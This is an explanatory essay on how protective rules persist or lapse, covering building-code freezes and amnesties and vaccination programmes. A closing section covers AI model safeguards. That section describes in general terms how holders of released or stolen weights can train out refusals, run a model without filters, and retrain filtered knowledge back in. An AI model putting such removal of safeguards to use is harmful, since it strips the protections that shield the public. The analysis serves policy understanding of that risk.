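The spread of any rule for new items, whether buildings, cars or AI chips, depends on two rates. Let *g* be the yearly rate at which the stock grows and *d* the yearly rate at which old items retire. If there are *N* buildings when a code takes effect, there will be *N*e^(*gt*) after *t* years. Nobody is adding unprotected buildings any more, so those can only dwindle, and *N*e^(−*dt*) of them will be left. Dividing the second number by the first gives the share still unprotected, e^(−(*g*+*d*)*t*). The protected share is therefore

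1 − e^(−(*g*+*d*)*t*).

Suppose, in round numbers, that a town's building stock grows by 1 percent a year and that 0.5 percent of it is retired each year. Twenty years after a building code takes effect, the protected share is 1 − e^(−0.3), or about 26 percent. If the town started with 100 buildings, it would have about 122, of which 32 met the code and 90 predated it. An earthquake would endanger only about a tenth fewer old buildings than before.

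For cars, the history of unleaded petrol gives a rough estimate of *g* + *d*. Unleaded passed half of American petrol output by 1982, about seven years after the first cars with catalytic converters. A stock reaches the halfway point in seven years if *g* and *d* add up to about 10 percent a year. People drive new cars further than old ones, which makes the estimate too high, but some owners put leaded petrol in converter cars, which makes it too low.

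| | Buildings (*g* + *d* = 1.5%) | Cars (*g* + *d* = about 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Protected after 5 years | 7% | 39% |
| Protected after 10 years | 14% | 63% |
| Protected after 20 years | 26% | 86% |
| Time to reach half | 46 years | 7 years |

The same arithmetic applies after a repeal. Suppose the town abolishes its code after 20 years and every builder immediately returns to the old methods. Twenty years later, 29 of the 32 protected buildings are still standing. The protected share has fallen from 26 to 19 percent, mostly because of new construction.

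The formula assumes that every building is equally likely to be demolished in a given year. Owners tend to demolish old buildings first, so unprotected buildings probably disappear somewhat faster than the formula implies. It also assumes that every new building complies with the code. If half of them don't, the protected share after 20 years is 13 percent instead of 26.

### How much damage codes prevent

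In 1992 Hurricane Andrew destroyed 25,000 homes in Florida and damaged four times as many, according to The Journalist's Resource. The storm exposed construction practices that had been inadequate for decades. Florida responded with a statewide building code, which has been in force since the early 2000s and is among the strictest in the country. ACHR News' *Florida Building Code Could Increase Installation Costs, But Reduce Energy* reported at the time that the code could raise the cost of a new home by 12 percent in some areas, and that part of the increase would pay for more efficient heating and cooling.

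Simmons, Czajkowski and Done analysed insurance payments for wind damage from 2001 to 2010 in *Economic Effectiveness of Implementing a Statewide Building Code* (2018). They estimate that the code cut losses by up to 72 percent and saved $6 for every $1 it added to construction costs. The savings covered the added cost after about eight years.

This evidence is stronger than most because it comes from claims that insurers paid. But 72 percent is the upper end of the estimate. A newer roof resists wind better than an old one under any code, so a simple comparison of new and old homes would credit the code with some of the effect of age. Florida is also an unusually favourable place for such a code because hurricanes hit it often. The eight-year payback period helps explain why a code that pays for itself still meets resistance. A buyer who moves after five years won't have recovered the cost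 unless the next buyer pays extra for a stronger house.

National estimates rely on modelling. *Building Codes Save*, a study by the US disaster agency FEMA, estimates the yearly losses that modern codes prevent in buildings put up since 2000.

| Hazard | Buildings since 2000 that benefit | Losses avoided per year | Average per building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane winds | 9.2 million | $1.1 billion | $120 |
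| Floods | 786,000 | $484 million | $616 |
| Earthquakes | 2.4 million | $60 million | $25 |

FEMA modelled 18.1 million buildings and found avoided losses in about half of them, according to Security Magazine's *FEMA publishes loss prevention and natural disaster study*. It counted damage to buildings and their contents but not deaths or injuries, so its estimate understates the benefit. It projects $132 billion in avoided losses between 2000 and 2040. That projection assumes that construction continues at its recent pace and that the share following modern codes keeps to its trend (International Code Council's *New FEMA study projects implementing I-Codes could save $600 billion by 2060*).

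The National Association of Home Builders objected in *FEMA Study Shows Resilience Value of Building Codes but Understates Cost Impact* (2020) that the agency had understated the cost of building to newer codes. The objection is fair to raise against anyone who uses the study's figures to argue for a code, because avoided losses alone cannot show whether the code was worth the money.

The ratio of $11 to $1 comes from the National Institute of Building Sciences, which did weigh costs against benefits. The ratio is 12 to 1 for earthquakes, 10 to 1 for hurricanes and 6 to 1 for floods. The Institute counts a broader range of benefits than FEMA, including avoided deaths, injuries, post-traumatic stress and business interruptions (Building Design+Construction's *Hazard mitigation provisions in codes save lives and protect property*). It estimates the extra cost at only about 1 percent of the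 cost of construction.

The institute compared buildings designed to the 2018 model codes with buildings of 1990-era design, so the ratio measures nearly three decades of improvements together. Legislators cannot use it to judge what one further update would be worth, which they have to do when builders ask them to leave a code unchanged.

### Who has a stake in the code

Insurers have the clearest interest in building codes. Hurricane Andrew put 11 insurance companies out of business, and insurers don't pay to build stronger houses. They can also encourage enforcement through an industry scheme that grades local governments on how strong their codes are and how well they enforce them. In Florida, both the code and better enforcement reduced losses, with the code accounting for most of the reduction.

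Mortgage lenders generally require borrowers to insure the building, because it is the lender's security if the borrower stops paying. A house that no insurer will cover is therefore hard to mortgage and hard to sell. This requirement supports a building code only where insurers distinguish good construction from bad, and it does little where people build with their own savings and go without insurance.

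Building tradespeople have to learn the code, and North Carolina must offer them classes before changes take effect. Manufacturers invest in it too. Under North Carolina law, a factory-made building with an approved laboratory's label counts as meeting the code, with no further inspection of the factory's work. A manufacturer with this label would want to use it in as many states as possible. According to Contractor's *New I-Code Provisions Could Reduce Approval Barriers for Off-Site Construction*, the 2027 I-Codes include standards for factory-made buildings that seven states had already adopted, and the American military has adopted them too.

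These investments protect the code that people already know, which is not always the newest one. A crew trained on one edition has to learn the next, much as typists would have had to retrain to use a better keyboard. Builders may therefore oppose an update even if they would see little point in repealing the code.

The federal government can encourage states to keep their codes up to date by making disaster funding depend on it. After North Carolina's legislature restricted updates in 2023, NRDC's *General Assembly Overrides Governor Cooper’s Veto on House Bill 488* warned that the state would probably lose access to a federal programme that had given it $73.8 million for 25 projects. The grant condition did not prevent the law, and such a condition protects a code only while the grants continue.

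### Freezing the code in North Carolina

A building code can lose force without being repealed. A freeze keeps the existing rules but stops or delays new ones. If a code isn't enforced, its rules remain law but builders ignore them.

North Carolina's freeze began as a dispute about energy. The state's code council had spent two years on new rules to replace insulation and window standards from 2009. The North Carolina Home Builders Association argued that the extra insulation cost too much and that homes were already efficient enough, according to Canary Media's *North Carolina panel hits pause on new building energy efficiency rules*. The association then pushed for House Bill 488. Governor Roy Cooper vetoed the bill, saying that it stopped work to make homes safer and would eventually cost owners and renters more. The legislature overrode his veto in August 2023, although many other construction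 and design organisations opposed the bill (Boling (2023), in *North Carolina Republicans Override Veto of Bill Overhauling Construction Code Commission*).

The North Carolina law's bans on changing the energy, mechanical and fuel-gas rules for homes expired on 1 January 2026. The bill originally banned new energy rules until 2031, but negotiators cut this to 2026, according to Ward and Smith's *Decoding the Recent Changes to North Carolina Code and Zoning Regulations*. News reports, such as Boraks's *North Carolina lawmakers override veto of bill that delays building code updates* (2023), described the law as blocking updates to key parts of the code until 2031, but that is when the next comprehensive revision of the residential code takes effect. Another will follow every six years. A new Residential Code Council can make smaller amendments between these revisions, but only if nine of its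 13 members agree.

The law also weakened enforcement. Except in the windiest areas, it stopped local governments from requiring routine inspections of exterior sheathing, the panels fixed to the outside of the frame.

The legislature also postponed the 2024 edition of the state's whole code, which the state had already prepared, from January to July 2025. In March 2025, the North Carolina General Assembly's *Disaster Recovery Act of 2025* (2025), a law to help the state recover from Hurricane Helene, postponed it again. The delay ends about a year after officials certify that the code is in print and that the Residential Code Council has all its members, so leaving a council seat empty would prolong it.

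In January 2026 the 2018 code still applied, and the Town of Winterville's *NC Building Codes*, a page for local builders, gave no date for the next code. In August the International Code Council's *North Carolina* page still gave the date only as "some time after April 1, 2026". The legislature has since reorganized the institutions again. *Changes To Affect Building Permit Fees In N.C* (Eastwood, 2026) reported that from January 2027 both councils will belong to the state's Department of Labor and permits will carry a new state fee of $10 to $100. Local governments will continue to do the inspections.

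### California's moratorium

A 2025 California budget law, AB 130, stops most changes to state and local residential building standards from 1 October 2025 to 1 June 2031 (California Building Standards Commission, *AB 130 (Chapter 22, Statutes of 2025) and Impact on Process*, 2025).

Accounts differ on how much California's freeze on residential building codes prevents. NAHB's *California Tackles Housing Costs with Building Code Freeze, Permitting Reforms* (2025) describes a ban on any change to residential codes except in emergencies or to protect homes from wildfire. But the state's building officials, who opposed the law, note that California will still adopt new model codes every three years (CALBO, 2025). The law mainly affects the stricter requirements that the state and its cities add. A city can still keep its existing local rules, protect homes against wildfire, or make a change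 that the state commission considers necessary for health and safety (Best Best & Krieger's *AB 130 and SB 131 Include Updates to Major California Housing Laws*).

One part of the law permanently restricts what state agencies can propose between editions of the building code, which are published every three years, according to the California Building Standards Commission's *2025 Legislative Changes*.

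### The argument over housing costs

California's legislators adopted the freeze because housing there is the least affordable in the country, and because people who lost homes in the Los Angeles fires of January 2025 were struggling to rebuild. By one count, officials had issued fewer than 100 permits for more than 1,200 applications. Under stable rules, builders do not have to redesign a house model or retrain a crew every few years. *Building Code Reform Needs Longer Cycles and More Scrutiny* (Erickson, 2026) argues that longer intervals would also let cities see how new provisions work in practice.

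Builders also have a safety argument against costly code updates. Someone who cannot afford a new home stays in an old one, which no recent code protects. Suppose an update reduced the growth of the building stock from 1 percent a year to 0.8. After 20 years, the share of buildings protected by a recent code would be 23 percent instead of 26. If the update made each new building only slightly safer, the town could be less safe overall.

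The case against a freeze depends on how long buildings last. At the rates used above, about 9 percent of the buildings standing at the end of a six-year freeze would have been built during it, and more than three quarters of those would still be in use 50 years later. Rebuilding them would be expensive even after the legislature voted to end the freeze.

Which side is right depends on the provision. The builders have a stronger case against a requirement that adds a lot to the price and guards against a small risk, and much of the dispute in both states has been about energy rules. Their case is weaker against requiring a few dollars' worth of metal connectors in a place that gets hurricanes. A blanket freeze applies to both kinds of requirement, unless it has exceptions like California's for health and safety.

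### Turkey's amnesties for illegal buildings

Turkey has kept its building code but repeatedly excused people from following it. Since the 1960s, successive governments have granted building amnesties, in which owners pay a fee to make an illegal building legal. *Türkiye’de Depremin 25 Yılı*, a report by Istanbul's planning agency (IPA), counts eight such laws.

Turkey's latest building amnesty, which the government called "zoning peace", dates from May 2018, a few weeks before national elections. Owners could get a registration certificate for an unlawful structure built before the end of 2017 by applying and paying (LSE, 2023). No engineer had to check whether the building would stand. Officials relied on what the owner declared, and the owner was solely responsible for earthquake safety (Build Change, *2023 Turkey Needs Assessment*, 2023).

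The amnesty had several attractions. Many people in informal settlements wanted legal title to their homes, and the agency in charge of the scheme had noted that half of all buildings in the country did not meet the codes. Enforcing the law would have meant repairing or demolishing a huge number of homes. Many municipalities supported the amnesty, including some run by the opposition, according to GZERO Media's *Will Turkey’s lax building standards cause Erdogan’s downfall?*. It also raised money, with estimates ranging from 7.5 billion to 26 billion lira.

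On 6 February 2023, the largest earthquake in modern Turkish history killed 53,537 people in Turkey (Yildirim (2024), in *Lessons From the 2023 Kahramanmaraş Earthquake*). More than 200,000 buildings collapsed or were heavily damaged. Of the 3,152,000 construction amnesty certificates issued nationwide, 294,166 were for buildings in the provinces the earthquake hit, according to Medya News' *Erdoğan makes U-turn on Turkey’s construction amnesty*.

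These numbers do not show how many people died because of the amnesty. Nobody has published a count of how many collapsed buildings had certificates, and *Unconditional authorization*, a study of the 2018 scheme, notes that it is unknown whether the registered buildings met the standards. A certificate might cover a sound house whose owner had never applied for a permit. Most of the dangerous buildings would probably still have been standing in 2023 without the amnesty, because the state had taken no action against them for years. But the amnesty removed a legal reason to repair them, and each amnesty gave builders reason to expect another.

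President Erdoğan had praised the zoning amnesty in 2019, but in March 2023 he ruled out any more (Duvar English's *Erdoğan expresses regret over zoning amnesties after collapsed buildings*). Even if governments keep that promise, the buildings already registered will stay as they are until their owners replace or strengthen them.

### Which kind of failure is commonest

Non-enforcement is probably the most common of the three, although no reliable count exists. It requires no vote and can happen one building at a time. If the agency's figure is right, it affected about half the buildings in Turkey. In Florida, poor construction went on for decades before Hurricane Andrew.

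Freezes and delays in code updates are easier to see and may be spreading in the United States. Connecticut has joined a possible trend towards longer intervals between updates, mainly because of affordability (Building Design+Construction's *Connecticut joins possible trend of longer building code cycles* (2026)). Other states are still updating their codes. New Jersey adopted the 2024 model codes in August 2026, and Florida's next edition takes effect at the end of December.

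Repeal seems rare. The home builders who won freezes in North Carolina and California left the existing codes in place, and Turkey kept its standards through every amnesty. Abolishing a code would anger insurers, lenders and much of the construction industry, and it would save little for builders who already know how to comply. A builder who wants to cut costs can do so more quietly where inspections are lax, because a house with too little steel in its walls looks the same as a sound one until a storm or earthquake hits.

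## Why vaccination has to be renewed with every generation

Two doses of measles vaccine usually protect a child for life, but every child born afterwards starts without lasting protection. The clinics, refrigerators, records and laws that support vaccination can last for decades, but they protect a new child only if someone gives her the doses. A community loses immunity as unvaccinated children replace older people who were immune, unlike a house, which keeps the strength it got from a building code even after the code is repealed. Vaccination is closer in this respect to the AI safeguards that developers have to add again to each new model.

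### How many people need to be immune

The answer depends on how contagious the disease is, which epidemiologists measure with the basic reproduction number, R0. This is the average number of people one infected person would infect if nobody were immune. Estimates for measles usually run from 12 to 18. The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), the World Health Organization's office for the Americas, uses 18, according to Texas Border Business' *United States and Mexico Lose Measles Elimination Status Amid Continued Outbreaks* (2026).

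If a share *p* of the population is immune, one case infects only R0(1 − *p*) other people on average. An outbreak dies out when that number is below 1, which happens when

*p* > 1 − 1/R0.

The right-hand side is the herd immunity threshold. For an R0 of 12 it is 1 − 1/12, or 91.7 percent, and for an R0 of 18 it is 94.4 percent. Above the threshold, people who cannot be vaccinated also get some protection, because too few people are left for the virus to keep spreading.

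Two doses are 97 percent effective, according to *Canada loses measles elimination status after three decades* (Ljunggren and Steenhuysen, 2025), so coverage has to be a little higher than the threshold. Dividing the threshold by 0.97 gives a required coverage of 94.5 percent for the lower R0 and 97.4 percent for the higher one. The usual target of 95 percent is therefore barely enough in the first case and too low in the second.

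The formula assumes that people mix at random, so a place with high average coverage can still have dangerous gaps. Suppose a district has 20 schools of equal size, with 99 percent coverage in 18 of them and 59 percent in the other two. The district's average is 95 percent, but with an R0 of 12, one case in either of those two schools would infect about five other pupils. The recent North American outbreaks began in close-knit Mennonite communities before spreading to other areas with low coverage, according to Gulf News' *Measles resurgence ends elimination status in the US and Mexico*.

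### How quickly unprotected children accumulate

Suppose a country has 1 million children in each of 13 school years, and coverage among new pupils falls from 95 to 90 percent and stays there. At 95 percent coverage, 78,500 children in each year group lack protection, including those for whom the vaccine did not work. At 90 percent, the number is 127,000. Each new year group therefore adds 48,500 unprotected children to the total.

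| Years after the fall in coverage | Unprotected pupils | Share of all pupils |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,020,500 | 7.9% |
| 1 | 1,069,000 | 8.2% |
| 2 | 1,117,500 | 8.6% |
| 5 | 1,263,000 | 9.7% |
| 13 | 1,651,000 | 12.7% |

With an R0 of 12, an outbreak can grow once more than one pupil in 12, or 8.3 percent, is unprotected. The schools pass that limit in the second year, although 11 of the 13 year groups still have the old coverage.

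The actual fall in American coverage has been smaller. Among kindergartners, coverage with the combined measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine fell from 95.2 percent in 2019–20 to 92.4 percent in 2025–26, according to The Rio Times' *US and Mexico Lose Measles-Free Status* (2026). That drop raises the unprotected share from about 7.7 to 10.4 percent, an increase of more than a third.

When vaccination rates fall, a measles outbreak may not follow for years, because somebody has to bring the virus in. Meanwhile, parents who skip the vaccine see no ill effects, and fewer and fewer of them have ever met anyone with measles. But missed vaccinations are easier to fix than weak buildings, because a nurse can vaccinate a ten-year-old about as cheaply as a baby.

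### What keeps a vaccination programme running

Measles vaccine loses strength in heat, so everyone who handles it has to keep it cold, usually between 2 and 8°C, from the factory to the clinic. The refrigerators last for years, but one long power cut can ruin the vaccine inside. Parents and doctors know from a routine schedule when each dose is due. American children normally get the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine at 12 to 15 months and again at four to six years, when many of them are seeing a doctor anyway.

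Someone also has to pay for the vaccines. Congress created the Vaccines for Children programme in 1993, after a resurgence of measles. The programme buys vaccines for about half of American children, including those who are uninsured or on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. Private insurers pay for most of the rest.

Manufacturers also needed a reason to stay in the market. In the 1980s, lawsuits over alleged injuries drove several companies out of vaccine production, and Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. Under the act, people who believe a vaccine injured them must seek compensation from a public fund before they can sue the manufacturer. Claimants do not have to prove that anyone was at fault, and a tax on each dose pays for the fund.

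Every American state requires vaccination for school entry, and these requirements matter most for families who would otherwise put vaccination off. They make a place at school, which parents want for other reasons, depend on vaccination, much as North Carolina makes a new home's electricity supply depend on its insulation. How well this works depends on how easily parents can get an exemption.

### California's removal of personal-belief exemptions

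Until 2016, Californian parents could send unvaccinated children to school by stating that vaccination conflicted with their beliefs. After a measles outbreak that began at Disneyland, the state passed SB 277, which ended belief exemptions, including religious ones, from the 2016–17 school year. Children could still get medical exemptions, and the law did not apply to home schooling. Children who already had a belief exemption could keep it until they entered kindergarten or seventh grade, so the change took effect gradually.

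The state health department's figures for kindergartners show a clear improvement, followed by a slight decline.

| School year | All required vaccines | Medical exemptions |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–15 | 90.4% | 0.2% |
| 2015–16 | 92.8% | 0.2% |
| 2016–17 (first year of SB 277) | 95.6% | 0.5% |
| 2017–18 | 95.1% | 0.7% |
| 2018–19 | 94.8% | 0.9% |

SB 277 probably did not cause the whole increase. Coverage had already risen by 2.4 points the year before the law applied. Schools were also becoming stricter about "conditional" admission, which lets children start school before finishing their doses. The share of kindergartners admitted this way fell from 6.9 percent in 2014–15 to 1.9 percent in 2016–17. Ending belief exemptions could not have produced a change that large, since only 2.4 percent of kindergartners had one in 2015–16.

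When the law ended belief exemptions, some parents got medical exemptions instead. Medical exemptions rose by 0.7 percentage points over three years, equal to about three tenths of the belief exemptions that had ended. A few doctors wrote large numbers of them, sometimes for a fee, creating a small market for getting around the rule, as had happened with diesel emission controls. In 2019 the legislature gave the state power to review exemptions from doctors who wrote five or more a year, and medical exemptions then fell. Medical exemptions were easier to police than diesel trucks because the state only had to check paperwork from a limited number of doctors.

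### How one recommendation reaches many programmes

Federal vaccine policy has relied since 1964 on the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), a panel of outside experts that advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should get which vaccines. Laws on private insurance, Medicaid, veterans' benefits and Vaccines for Children all tie benefits to ACIP's recommendations (Your Local Epidemiologist, *A win for your access to vaccines, federal accountability, and health*, 2026). In some states, pharmacists may not give a vaccine without an ACIP recommendation, according to UA.News' *No new vaccine recommendations issued in the US*.

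The vaccine laws attach benefits to whatever the committee recommends, so legislators don't have to amend several laws whenever a new vaccine appears. But this also lets whoever controls the committee change several programmes at once. The laws therefore do little to protect any particular vaccine, whereas cars with catalytic converters protected unleaded petrol because their owners needed that particular fuel.

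People may also have to pay for a vaccine that has not been recommended. In August 2026 the Food and Drug Administration approved a new flu vaccine from Moderna for people aged 50 and over. IBTimes UK's *Americans Could Face Years of Paying Out of Pocket for New Vaccines* (2026) describes Ron Kroening, a 63-year-old with asthma who had to pay $40 for it because ACIP had not recommended it. Most private plans must cover a recommended vaccine free of charge, but only from the first plan year that begins at least a year after the recommendation. For a plan that follows the calendar year, free coverage would start in January 2028 if the recommendation came in December 2026, but in January 2029 if it came in January 2027.

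### The changes of 2025 and 2026

Robert F. Kennedy Jr. spent years campaigning against vaccines before he became health secretary. In June 2025, he dismissed all 17 members of ACIP. He called the old committee a "rubber stamp for industry profit-taking agendas" (Christensen, Howard and McPhillips, 2026, *US judge blocks Kennedy’s efforts to overhaul US vaccine policy*). The members he chose voted to weaken the recommendations on COVID-19 vaccines and on the hepatitis B vaccine for newborns.

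On 5 January 2026 the CDC went further, without consulting even the new committee. It cut the number of diseases for which it routinely recommended childhood vaccines from 17 to 11, according to The Defender's *Children’s Health Defense Will Appeal Rulings in High-Profile Vaccine Lawsuit* (2026). The Defender belongs to Children's Health Defense, which Kennedy used to chair. Government lawyers said the old schedule had made the United States an outlier among comparable countries, and that the CDC acted only after a review President Trump had ordered.

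The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. The academy's *Federal Judge Blocks Immunization Schedule Changes, Stays ACIP Member Appointments* (2026) reports that on 16 March Judge Brian Murphy suspended the new schedule, 13 of Kennedy's appointments and every vote the new members had taken. He found that the CDC had unlawfully bypassed ACIP and given no adequate reason for the change. He also found that the committee lacked the balance the law requires, since only about six of its 15 members had meaningful expertise in vaccines. His order is preliminary and applies only while the case continues.

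The legal links between ACIP and other programmes had made the committee worth capturing, but they also helped the plaintiffs. Because Congress had written ACIP's recommendations into several laws, the judge held that the CDC could not change the schedule without the committee.

The government appealed only the suspension of the appointments, so the January schedule will stay suspended even if the government wins. Siri, a lawyer who supported Kennedy's changes, makes the same point with regret in *My Perspective on the ACIP Lawsuit*. At a hearing on 6 October, Chief Judge David Barron said Murphy had not explained in his order why he had the authority to block the appointments, according to Raymond (2026), in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*.

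ACIP has not met since December 2025. The government's lawyer told the appeals court that any new members would probably face another lawsuit. Siri and experts quoted by UA.News, who hold opposite views on vaccines, both disagree and say that Kennedy could have appointed a new committee at any time. The CDC published a request for nominations on 30 October, and the next meeting is due in February 2027 (Jaxen, 2026, *Health Officials Miss Childhood Vaccine Safety Report Deadline*).

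### Which supports held

The court preserved the old schedule, but nobody can add to it while ACIP has too few members to vote. This is similar to freezing a building code, except that vaccines need more frequent decisions. Existing recommendations for measles vaccine still apply, but patients may have to pay for newer products.

Insurers kept covering vaccines at first. In September 2025 their trade association, AHIP, promised that until the end of 2026 its members would keep covering every vaccine ACIP had recommended by the start of that month. Insurers also appear to be paying for products against respiratory syncytial virus, a common lung infection, even though the court suspended the recommendation for them. Insurers can gain from covering vaccines if doing so reduces the hospital bills they pay, but the promise was voluntary and temporary.

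Medical societies and states produced alternatives to the federal advice. The American Academy of Pediatrics publishes its own childhood schedule, and California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed an alliance in 2025 to issue joint recommendations. Doctors and state officials can follow these, but the recommendations cannot by themselves require private insurers nationwide to pay.

Vaccination rules for school entry proved fairly independent of the federal government because states make them. Between 2019 and 2021, New York, Maine and Connecticut followed California in ending non-medical exemptions. In January 2026, New Jersey expanded its immunization registry and let private educational institutions require more vaccines than the state does.

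Other states have moved the opposite way. In January 2025, West Virginia's governor ordered officials to accept religious exemptions, which led to a series of lawsuits. That September, Florida's surgeon general announced that the state would try to end all its school vaccine requirements. The health department can remove some of them, but the requirements for measles, polio and several other diseases are in state law, so the legislature must vote to end them. As with the American ban on lead in road fuel, a requirement written into statute is harder to remove than one an agency added.

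Courts may weaken vaccination rules in the stricter states. In December 2025 the US Supreme Court told an appeals court to reconsider a challenge by Amish parents and schools to New York's refusal to allow religious exemptions.

### How Canada and the United States lost their measles status

International health officials consider measles eliminated from a country when the virus no longer spreads continuously there, even if travellers still bring in cases. A country loses this status if one lineage of the virus circulates there continuously for at least 12 months. Canada had held the status since 1998 and the United States since 2000.

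Canada lost its measles elimination status in November 2025, after an outbreak that began in October 2024 with a case from abroad. The outbreak infected more than 6,400 people, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada nears measles-free status as U.S., Mexico and Bolivia lose elimination designation* (2026). Canadian officials declared the outbreak over on 19 October 2026, but the country must go 12 months without transmission to regain the status.

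PAHO withdrew measles elimination status from the United States, Mexico and Bolivia on 17 November 2026. It dated the start of the US chain of transmission to 20 January 2025. By 12 November the United States had 5,412 confirmed cases for the year, more than double the 2025 total. CNA's *US loses measles elimination status after nearly three decades* reports that states have recorded 13 deaths since the start of 2025, ten of them in 2026, including seven in Pennsylvania. Nearly all the people infected were unvaccinated or did not report their vaccination status.

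Kennedy and other officials argue that vaccination was declining long before they took office, and MMR coverage among kindergartners had indeed fallen to 92.7 percent by 2023–24. But kindergarten coverage is not yet a good measure of the effect of Kennedy's policies, because children who started kindergarten in 2025 were due their first dose in about 2021. The choices parents of babies are making now will not show up fully in kindergarten records until around 2030.

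Canada's experience also suggests that federal leaders are only part of the explanation. An immunologist quoted in CNN's *Canada is poised to lose its measles elimination status* said Canadian politicians have supported vaccination more consistently than American ones. She blamed misinformation, disruption to health care during the COVID-19 pandemic, and lenient exemption rules in some provinces.

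PAHO's director, Jarbas Barbosa, said elimination "is not a trophy that is won once and placed on a shelf", but a country that loses the status faces no formal penalty. PAHO asks it for a corrective plan. Countries that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol risked losing trade, but PAHO has nothing similar to offer or withhold. The CDC has given state and local health departments $100 million for their response, which the departments' officials say is far too little.

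### Consent and trust

Opponents of school vaccine requirements argue that vaccination should require parents' consent, because parents normally decide whether a healthy child receives a medical treatment that carries a small risk of serious harm. Religious parents may also object that the state will educate their child only if they act against their faith. Children's Health Defense has asked a New Jersey court to overturn that state's new rules on these grounds, and because officials adopted them without a public hearing (The Defender, *Children's Health Defense Urges New Jersey Appeals Court to Overturn Latest Changes*).

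They also doubt that the officials who recommend vaccines examine the risks properly. Siri says ACIP's former members were interested in promoting vaccines and paid little or no attention to safety. One of the objectors' better examples concerns the 1986 Act, which required the health department to work towards safer childhood vaccines and report to Congress. According to The Defender's *HHS Misses Deadline for Task Force Report on Safer Childhood Vaccines*, the department disbanded the task force for this work in 1998 and restored it only in August 2025, after a lawsuit. That is a real lapse, but it does not show that the vaccines were unsafe, and the CDC had other systems for detecting side effects throughout those years.

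In August 2026 President Trump ordered the task force to recommend changes, including separate vaccines for measles, mumps and rubella. The task force missed its 8 November deadline. Separate vaccines might reassure some parents, but a child would need six injections instead of two, and families could miss some of the extra appointments.

The public-health case for requiring vaccination is that it protects other people from harm. Babies under a year old are usually too young for routine measles vaccination, and some people with weak immune systems can never have it, so they depend on the people around them being vaccinated. The case for compulsion is therefore strong for measles, but much weaker for tetanus, which does not pass from person to person. Someone can object to one requirement without objecting to all of them.

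Trust matters more to vaccination than to most protective measures because the programme needs the cooperation of new parents every year. A parent who distrusts the vaccine schedule may keep the next child unvaccinated, whereas a homeowner who distrusts the building code still lives in a house that meets it. A strict school rule may get that parent to vaccinate without making her trust the schedule. California's figures show that such rules can raise coverage within a year or two, but not whether parents would keep vaccinating if the state repealed the rules.

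### Why smallpox vaccination could stop

Smallpox is the only human disease that vaccination has eradicated. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Countries then no longer needed to vaccinate new generations. The United States had already stopped routine vaccination in 1972, once the risk of an imported case had become very small.

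Several features of smallpox and its vaccine made this possible. The R0 of smallpox was probably between 3.5 and 6, which puts the herd immunity threshold at 71 to 83 percent, well below that for measles. No other animal carried the virus, so it could not survive once people stopped passing it on. Nearly everyone who caught it developed a recognisable rash, and the disease spread slowly enough for health workers to find each patient's contacts and vaccinate them. The freeze-dried vaccine could last for weeks without refrigeration, and it left a scar that let workers see who had already been vaccinated.

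Few other diseases have all these features. The bacteria that cause tetanus live in soil, influenza circulates in birds, and most people who catch polio have no symptoms, so they can spread it unnoticed. Measles has no animal reservoir and there is an excellent vaccine, so it could in principle be eradicated. But it is far more contagious than smallpox, and people start spreading it about four days before the rash appears.

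Even smallpox still needs some precautions. One laboratory in the United States and one in Russia keep stocks of the virus, and most people born since the 1970s have no immunity to it, so everyone now depends on those laboratories to contain it.

Few hazards other than infectious diseases have a comparable end point. Building codes do not make earthquakes less frequent, and banning a chemical does not destroy the knowledge of how to make it, which is why CFC-11 could reappear after the worldwide ban.

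## Whether safeguards inside AI models can be made hard to remove

Copies of an AI model can remain after its developer withdraws it, just as knowledge of how to make a banned chemical remains after the ban. A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable computers can run the model without asking the developer, and can change its behavior by training it further. How long a model's safeguards last therefore depends largely on who has the weights.

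### Where the safeguards sit

Developers build a language model in stages. During pretraining, the model acquires most of its knowledge by learning to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text. Developers can leave hazardous documents out of this collection. During post-training, they teach the model to follow instructions, hold a conversation, and refuse certain requests. Some also try "unlearning", which means suppressing knowledge the model already has. A company that hosts a model on its own computers can add software that checks requests and answers, and can watch for customers who seem to be planning harm.

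| Safeguard | If the company hosts the model | If the company releases the weights | If someone steals the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection of training data | The model lacks the knowledge unless a user supplies it | A holder can train the knowledge back in | Same as for released weights |
| Training to refuse | Holds until a user finds a way round it | A holder can undo it | Same as for released weights |
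| Filters and monitoring | The company can update them or close an account | A holder can run the model without them | They stay behind on the company's computers |

The research group EleutherAI writes in *Deep Ignorance*, an introduction to its work on open-weight models, that refusal training and input filters can work only where people reach the model through an interface that the developer monitors. Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that even on these hosted models, users have found easy ways around the filters.

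A thief can do anything with a model's weights that someone who downloads openly released weights can. Stolen weights may have weaker protection than released ones, because a company that expects to keep its weights private can rely on its filters and has less reason to clean the training data.

### One altered copy is enough

A dangerous capability survives as long as one working copy of the model does, and nobody can recall copies that strangers have made. A safeguard lasts only if the developer keeps it in place, everyone who holds the weights refrains from removing it, and later models also include it.

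If 5,000 people download a model and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of removing its safeguards and sharing the result, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999^5,000, or about 99 percent. Everyone else can then use the altered copy. If owners removed the emissions controls from diesel trucks at the same rate, about five trucks in 5,000 would pollute heavily and the rest would stay clean.

A new model can also lack a safeguard even though no one removed it. Developers have to choose the training data and teach refusals again for each model they train from scratch, and outsiders may not notice if they stop. OpenAI reported filtering hazardous biological material out of the training data for the open-weight model it released in August 2025. But Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told Fortune (2025) that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about such work, because of competition and worries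 about copyright.

Hosting a model removes much of this asymmetry, because the company can add a filter for every customer on the same day, close an account or retire the model. As with leaded petrol, controlling the supplier works better than controlling every user. But the company can also drop a safeguard for every customer at once, and developers have changed their safety commitments before.

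### How far open-weight models trail

Released models also become less important as better ones appear. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. On an index that combines many tests into one score, the average gap was 8 points, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

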